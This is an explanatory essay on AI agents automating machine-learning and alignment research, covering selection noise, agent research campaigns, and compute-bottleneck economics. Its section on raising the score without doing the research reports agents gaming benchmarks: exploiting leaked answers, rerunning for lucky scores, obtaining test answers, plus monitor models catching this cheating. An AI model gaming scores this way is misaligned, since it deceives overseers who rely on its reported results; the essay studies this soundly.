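Earlier agents on MLE-bench often got worse the longer they ran. Their developers blamed overfitting, in which the agents adapted their solutions to the examples used for scoring. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected noise instead, because those agents scored their own work and could split the data differently each time. A weak solution could get the best score on a lucky split, and a bug could produce a perfect score that no later solution would beat.

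To test this, they fixed the split before the search began. The agents trained on 80% of the labelled data, a separate program scored every candidate on a hidden 10%, and another hidden 10% was used to choose the final solution. With this setup, performance kept improving for 72 hours. Choosing the final solution with the first hidden portion, which had guided the whole search, worked almost as well as using the second, which suggests that the agents had not overfitted the first portion much.

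The remaining loss from imperfect selection was small. Choosing with the real test answers would have raised the final position by about 4 points.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer an explanation of why agents overfit so little. In one experiment, an agent improved a model but learned only whether each new version beat the best so far. The final model can then depend on the validation data only through that string of yes and no answers. If there are $M$ possible strings and $n$ validation examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap between measured and true accuracy is at most

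$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 5,000 examples, up to 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. About 14 million strings could lead to that seventh improvement, but their number has little effect because it enters the bound only through a logarithm.

On eight datasets, ranging from census records to language modelling, agents with this limited feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues compressed each winning strategy to at most 32 tokens, roughly a short sentence, and gave it to a fresh agent that had no validation data. The fresh agent largely reproduced the result, so most of the gain had come from general methods.

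This changed when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result was then more than 10% better on the validation data than on separate data. The extra gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a short description.

### Campaigns that take days

Some longer projects also have a clear score, and each test within them is still fairly short. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (a different group from the one that compared optimizers) had AI agents work on how to train a strong model when its only supervision comes from a weaker one. This AI safety problem might arise when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

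The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. A score of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset where the model has to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The best method scored 0.23.

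Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model use, close to the price of the 6,500 GPU-hours in the budget example. Anthropic announced the work in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), which introduces it with the question of how safety research can keep up with models that already help develop their successors.

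The gains held only partly elsewhere. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to mathematics and programming data, allowing changes to the settings but not to the method. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. They also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but its 0.5-point gain was within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the model's existing knowledge well enough, and they tried only one way of doing so.

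While developing the system, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents then improved much more slowly. Many ideas that sounded well founded did not work, and the pool clustered around a few approaches. The agents did better when each had a vague direction and could drop an idea after an early bad result. This comparison comes from development runs, so it is only suggestive. Nine agents with different starting directions improved faster and finished higher than nine without them.

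Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger campaign in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as flattering the user, stating known falsehoods and obeying harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that reduced it. The agents produced 1,601 methods in total. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents tried to improve on three to five benchmarks at once.

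In this campaign, proposing methods cost more than testing them. Testing about 150 methods per behaviour at half a GPU-hour each comes to 75 GPU-hours, or about $225 at $3 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours at the reported $4 an hour each cost up to $960 in inference. Model evaluation and idle GPUs would add to the testing cost, but cheaper inference would still help here, unlike in the example where a test took 65 GPU-hours.

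For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains largely held in conversations with an automated auditor and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. However, the agents' methods did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise for.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the top-scoring one would look about 2.6 standard errors better than it is.

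A second set of scores was supposed to catch methods that damaged the model's general abilities, but it was too noisy to catch moderate damage. The check rejected a method only when the drop was too large to be noise, which took about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The agents were looking for large gains on the main score, so nothing in the search discouraged losses of this size.

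In a trial closer to a company's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours and reached an audit score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training.

### Raising the score without doing the research

Agents in several of these projects sometimes raised the score in ways unrelated to the research problem. They found patterns in the test data that revealed answers, used repeated scoring to learn more than the researchers intended, or reran the same method until chance produced a high score. Wen and colleagues did not predict any of the tricks they saw, and new ones appeared after they patched the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

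These tricks harm selection in the same way as the bug described earlier that lets a model train on the test data. AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11 of 20 research problems. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read the code behind each solution and found problems in five of the 11. In one of those five, the agent had obtained the test answers.

Cheating need not ruin a campaign. Chen and colleagues had one model check each method's code before it could get a score, and another look for cheating afterwards. The second model confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a higher score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Such checks also add to the work of verification, and if people have to read the code, checking can take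 longer than the experiments.

### Research without an agreed score

In 2024 and 2025, several groups released systems that write whole research papers. *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used a model trained for peer review to grade 28 papers from five such systems. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 6 is acceptable, each system's average score was between 2.3 and 4.6. The model's reviews noted weak experiments in all 28 papers and doubtful novelty in 25.

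Zhu and colleagues argue that automated researchers fail at carrying out and verifying ideas rather than at having them. On PaperBench, which they cite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 1.8% of the credit for running the experiments and 0.7% for matching the published results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, and the grades come from a model whose accuracy is uncertain. The grading model gave three papers by The AI Scientist-v2 an average of 2.33, although human reviewers had scored one of that system's three workshop submissions above the acceptance threshold.

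Human peer review is also a noisy test. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. Half the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If the other half reflected true quality, a score would correlate with quality at about 0.71. Automated papers are also easy to produce in bulk. If each of a system's papers had a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and its developers could report only the accepted papers.

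The systems may also select their own results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found that two open-source systems chose which experiments to report partly by the experiments' scores on the test data. This is the winner's curse inside a single paper, and it is hard for a reader to detect. A language model looking for flaws like this was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the system's logs and code.

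Kirgis and colleagues tried to get a better verdict by having researchers review an agent's work on questions from their own papers. They used the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use, GPU time and full web access.

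They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with no human help beyond fixing the surrounding software. Before the study, nine of 11 colleagues who answered a survey expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the ones the authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak negative results, and presented those results as findings.

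The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents had AI reviewers, and the system's built-in review tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. In a run on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tried newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

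### Is it the price of the test or the judgment?

Cheap tests usually come with clear scores, so it is hard to tell which explains the successes. The cost of a single experiment, at least, does not distinguish the successes from the failures.

| Project | One experiment | What decides success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 5 minutes on 1 GPU | training loss | 11% less training time |
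| Ten alignment failures | 30 minutes on 1 GPU | several benchmarks | beat the human ideas on all 7 behaviours compared |
| Weak-to-strong training | under 2 hours | share of gap recovered | 0.97, compared with 0.23 for people |
| Idea search, pretraining | 25 minutes on 8 GPUs | training loss | 1.8 times faster, compared with 17 times for people |
| Two open-ended papers | for example, 7 GPU-hours per repeat | the original authors | both rejected |

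The experiments in the two rejected papers took more compute than most of the others, but not enough more to explain the result. In both cases, the agents used less than half of their budget for model use and finished with hours to spare, so the price of tests didn't hold them back. They could have afforded better tests but chose ones that were too small to answer the question.

The same language model, Claude Opus 4.8, also produced the successful methods for the ten alignment failures. It did not need good judgment there, because a poor idea got a low score within the hour and the agent moved on. Chen and colleagues tested this by starting 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so better initial judgment seems to matter little when a good test takes half an hour.

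In the open-ended projects, the agents had to judge for themselves whether the evidence was strong enough, and they failed at this. AI reviewers gave them the criticism they needed at little cost, raising many of the same problems that Kirgis and colleagues raised later. But the reviewers listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all roughly equal weight. A reviewer that rejects every draft also gives no guidance about which draft is better. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

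The effort of checking results still explains part of the difference between the two kinds of project, if human work is counted. A specialist needed days to review one paper, so the agents could not produce 150 papers and keep the best, as they could with training methods. A reliable automatic judge of research would make that possible and remove much of the difference.

None of these projects combined a clear score with only a handful of tests at the scale of a leading model. The closest was an attempt to transfer the weak-to-strong idea to Claude Sonnet 4, where a few configurations produced no effect above the noise. Chen and colleagues expect this problem to grow in their field, because some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Observing those failures reliably could take many long runs, so an automated researcher could no longer try hundreds of ideas.

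## How much better a researcher can extra inference buy when experiment compute is fixed?

A lab with a fixed amount of experiment compute can still use more inference to generate more ideas and to predict which are worth testing. The benefit is easiest to compare across cases when it is measured in experiments. Suppose a model helps a lab choose three ideas to test, and the best of them is as good as the best of 12 ideas chosen at random. The *experiment-equivalent gain* is then 4, because the lab would have needed four times as many tests if it had chosen ideas at random. The multiplier that Jaffe and Sherburn measured is similar, but with a human expert in place of random choice.

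### What a good choice of experiments is worth

In the earlier two-stage example, a lab screened 10,000 ideas with a predictor of accuracy 0.7 and fully tested 100 of them. Without the screen, it would have to test about 6,300 ideas to find an equally good one, or 63 times as many. The gain falls to about 29 times at an accuracy of 0.5 and about 9 times at 0.3. If each proposal takes 1 GPU-hour out of the same budget, the best plan at an accuracy of 0.7 matches about 2,200 unscreened tests, while the budget would cover only 98 such tests.

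The gains measured in practice are far smaller. Wang and colleagues had a model choose three of every 16 reinforcement-learning experiments. If the experiments' effects are normally distributed, we can convert the shortfall from the best of the 16 into the number of randomly chosen experiments that would have done equally well. The same conversion works, more roughly, for Foster and colleagues' Kaggle agents, which picked one of 15 candidates at each step.

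| Case | Ideas to choose from | Tests run | Random tests with the same result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal screen, accuracy 0.7 | 10,000 | 100 | 6,300 | 63 |
| Code reinforcement learning, no past records | 16 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Code reinforcement learning, with past records | 16 | 3 | 11 | about 4 |
| Kaggle agent, reading the candidates | 15 | 1 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Kaggle agent, reading plus pilot runs | 15 | 1 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |

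The last row flatters the method a little, since the pilot runs use experiment compute too.

Most of the gap comes from the number of ideas. A lab that picks three ideas out of 16 can gain at most a factor of 5.3, which it would get by always including the best one. For a pool this small, the formulas behind the ideal case predict that the three chosen tests match about 8 random ones without records and 10 with them. The measured values are 6 and 11, so the theory is reasonably accurate at this size. Nobody in these studies chose among more than 16 ideas at a time, and a pool of 10,000 has the problems described earlier, such as near-copies and a predictor that can't rank the very best ideas.

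The figure of 63 is also misleading because it is based on running all 6,300 random tests at once and keeping one winner. A lab with that many tests would run them in rounds and build on each success. In the earlier case of ten tests a round, where the average change is neutral and gains add up, random choice gains 1.54 standard deviations a round. Choosing the ten from 1,000 proposals with an accuracy of 0.7 gains about 3.0. Matching that in one round would take some 450 random tests, but two ordinary rounds of ten would do about as well. Choosing from the larger pool is therefore worth about twice as many tests, provided the lab has time for the extra rounds.

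Screening helps more when most changes do harm. If the average change makes the recipe worse by two standard deviations, ten random tests gain only 0.08 per round, while ten screened tests gain about 1.0, or about 12 times as much. A lab whose recipe is already highly tuned is probably closer to this case.

Extra inference adds little if the lab only uses it to generate more proposals of the same kind. In the neutral case, using ten times the inference to go from 1,000 proposals per round to 10,000 raises the gain per round from 3.0 to 3.5 standard deviations, or 16%. A better model can add more. In the Kaggle tests of AIRA2, the newer language model helped more than tripling the experiment compute, though that may be because it had memorised more solutions.

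### Substitutes or complements?

The same question applies to AI research as a whole. If AI systems could supply almost unlimited thinking, would a shortage of experiments still hold it back? Economists would ask whether thinking and experiments are *substitutes*, so that more of one makes up for less of the other, or *complements*, so that each is of little use without the other.

The usual formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

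$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of progress in AI software, $K$ is experiment compute, $L$ is the amount of thinking by people and AI systems, and $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. The formula raises each input to the power $\rho$, takes a weighted average and then undoes the power. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes when $\rho$ is above 0 ($\sigma$ above 1) and complements when $\rho$ is below 0. At $\rho = 0$ the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, $K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$.

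When compute is fixed, a negative $\rho$ limits how fast progress can get. Suppose today's compute and thinking are both 1, compute stays there, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is −0.2. As $L$ grows, the $L^{-0.2}$ term shrinks towards zero, and the rate of progress approaches $0.5^{1/(-0.2)} = 0.5^{-5} = 32$. Progress can therefore become at most about 30 times faster than today, however many AI researchers the lab adds.

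| Thinking multiplied by | Speed-up at ρ = 0 | At ρ = −0.2 | At ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| No limit | no limit | 32 | 5.7 |

The three columns hardly differ with ten times as much thinking, but they differ by a factor of more than six with a thousand times as much. So present-day data on labs whose researchers have become a few times more productive are not much use for estimating where the ceiling is.

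Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from how labs have actually spent their money. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 firm-years in all. If a lab chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants, then

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

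where $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of compute. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the lab buys more compute per employee, and $\sigma$ measures how strongly it responds.

Their first version uses this equation unchanged and gives $\sigma$ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At this value, compute and labour are strong substitutes, since labs would use six times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

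Their second version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This gives $\sigma$ = −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra frontier-scale experiments.

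The two versions disagree because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive. Labs bought far more compute per employee, as they would if it were a substitute for labor. Frontier-scale experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than chips became cheaper, and labs did not replace those experiments with people. Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version. The first has better data, but controlling for training compute changed the result, which should not have happened if that version were right.

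The second version also depends heavily on one assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, so the estimate of how labs respond to prices depends only on changes in headcount. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also fits poorly with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, though the two figures may not define research in the same way.

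### The case that the limit is weak

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that $\rho$ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. He expects a shortage of experiment compute to matter only after the amount of thinking has grown by several orders of magnitude.

Davidson argues, in part, that the estimates pointing to a low ceiling come from other industries, such as the figure of −0.4 for American manufacturing. Studies of this kind usually compare firms or years in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, so applying them to a thousandfold increase in thinking is a very long extrapolation. They also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI systems might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess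 was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a lab were as good as the best one.

He also thinks the ceilings are implausibly low. With $\rho$ at −0.4, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress by less than six times, and he finds anything below ten hard to believe. With that much thinking, he says, a lab could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising runs early and optimise every part of its software. These points are reasonable, but he bases the figure of ten on his own reasoning and conversations with researchers, not on measurement. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

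He argues more specifically that more efficient training increases the supply of experiments even if the supply of chips doesn't grow. Each time a lab halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The sceptic replies that labs use the saved compute to train larger models, so the number of experiments near the size of the largest model stays the same. Whitfill and Wu's second version incorporates this objection, because a more efficient algorithm makes research compute and training compute go further by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio.

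Who is right depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at full scale. The evidence, from the history of the transformer and other changes, is mixed. Whitfill and Wu represent how far researchers can extrapolate with a number $x$. If researchers can extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth of the size of a frontier run, $x$ is 1,000 and they can run a thousand times as many useful tests. A fixed $x$ doesn't affect Whitfill and Wu's estimate of $\sigma$. But if AI systems were better than people at extrapolating, $x$ would rise as thinking became cheaper, and thinking would replace experiment compute after all.

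Verifier accuracy matters for one item on Davidson's list, the better choice of experiments. In the neutral case, with ten tests a round and 1,000 proposals to choose from, an accuracy of 0.3 speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, 0.5 by 1.7 and 0.7 by about 2.0. Perfect prediction would speed it up by 2.1. So in this case better choice at most roughly doubles the pace, and a model that predicts moderately well already gets most of that gain. Larger gains would require better proposals.

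Davidson gives an extreme example, which he tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Unlimited AI researchers could simulate any experiment without running it by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so their predictions would have an accuracy of 1. Nobody could do this in practice, since it would use vastly more compute than the experiment, but it shows that the ceiling in the formula can't be absolute.

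At realistic accuracies, good predictions still rely on the results of earlier experiments. A lab that makes its recipe more unusual, or its models much larger, moves outside the range its old results cover, so it needs new experiments to keep its predictions accurate. Extra inference then acts as a complement to experiments, making them more valuable without removing the need for them.

### What has happened inside the labs

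Anthropic, which uses a lot of AI in its own research, reported a survey of its technical staff in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. On average, they estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had sped up its overall progress by less than a factor of two. One reason it gave was that progress also depends on compute, because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

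Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one capability score, and it found that the score rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times faster in the period up to Mythos Preview than before, depending on where it divided the two periods. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the acceleration to human research done without much help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic calls this attribution its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it can least support in public. It also investigated several early claims that the model had made a major discovery on its own, and found that each contribution was smaller or less independent than people first thought.

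Anthropic's later assessments are similar. In June it described Claude Mythos 5's research abilities as on the expected trend, and in July it judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

These findings fit the claim that tests limit progress, but they could have another explanation. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts the survey figure and guesses that the real speed-up in labour was about 1.55 times. It treats progress in algorithms as proportional to $L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$ and assumes that a third of all AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Under those assumptions, that speed-up would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The pace would then be well short of doubling mainly because AI hadn't helped the researchers that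 much.

Redwood Research and Anthropic also disagree about how much compute holds progress back. If labour really did speed up fourfold, Redwood Research's formula gives 1.75 times the overall progress. Doubling progress would take a labour speed-up of about 5.3 times by that formula, while Anthropic's figures imply about 40 times. If progress rises as a power of productivity, that power is about 0.4 for Redwood Research at a fourfold speed-up and about 0.19 for Anthropic. Anthropic's number implies that thinking can replace experiments to a much smaller extent, but the company has not published how it arrived at that number.

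Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reached a similar result from different data. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and nothing else became faster, their total output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. With the exponent of 0.55, research progress becomes 1.77 times as fast. Kwa gives reasons why the code figure may mislead, such as longer programs that do the same job, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree. His exponent, like Redwood Research's, is an informed guess, so neither estimate is independent evidence about the role of tests.

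In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure the feedback from AI to AI research more broadly. They estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in people or chips if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, raised research effort by at least 15%.

They estimate the threshold from rough numbers, assuming that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year. Multiplying effective training compute by about 2.7 adds around 6.5 points to the index, so each point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%, for AI progress to sustain itself. For the actual value, they spread Anthropic's fourfold productivity gain over the 16 points between Claude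 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% a point.

That 9% is probably too high, because it is a gain in staff productivity, and research as a whole would gain less. With the exponent of 0.55 for labour, the gain would be about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues note the same problem and think the fourfold figure is an overestimate. But they expect the return to rise as models improve, so it could still cross the threshold soon. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say the evidence for a bottleneck in experiments, data or compute is not overwhelming.

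The calculation reflects test cost only through the 9%, which would fall over time if experiments became the scarce input. It combines researchers, AI systems and experiments into a single quantity called research effort, so two labs could have the same research effort even if testing were ten times cheaper in one of them. Another recent model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)*, leaves out experiment compute, though it notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to thinking.

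Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where checking an idea takes little compute, so they predict larger gains in work such as making models run faster than in designing new architectures. This could produce a burst of progress that then fades. For example, if training a model involves two steps that use equal compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient, total compute can fall by at most half.

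Tests that take little compute don't guarantee continued gains either. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, and each attempt takes minutes. The Decoder reports that METR estimated the human work behind its 82 improvements at about 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed, and that contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly tuned entry, but they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and starts from the common observation that AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. When the remaining ideas are that hard to find, reducing the compute per test helps less than improving the proposals.

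No lab has held its experiment compute fixed while adding inference. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which by the same formula raises research effort by a factor of 1.6, as much as making every researcher 2.5 times as productive. Labs also draw experiment and inference compute from the same chips. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so that share must have started at 1% or less. No lab has published how much of its research compute now goes to inference.
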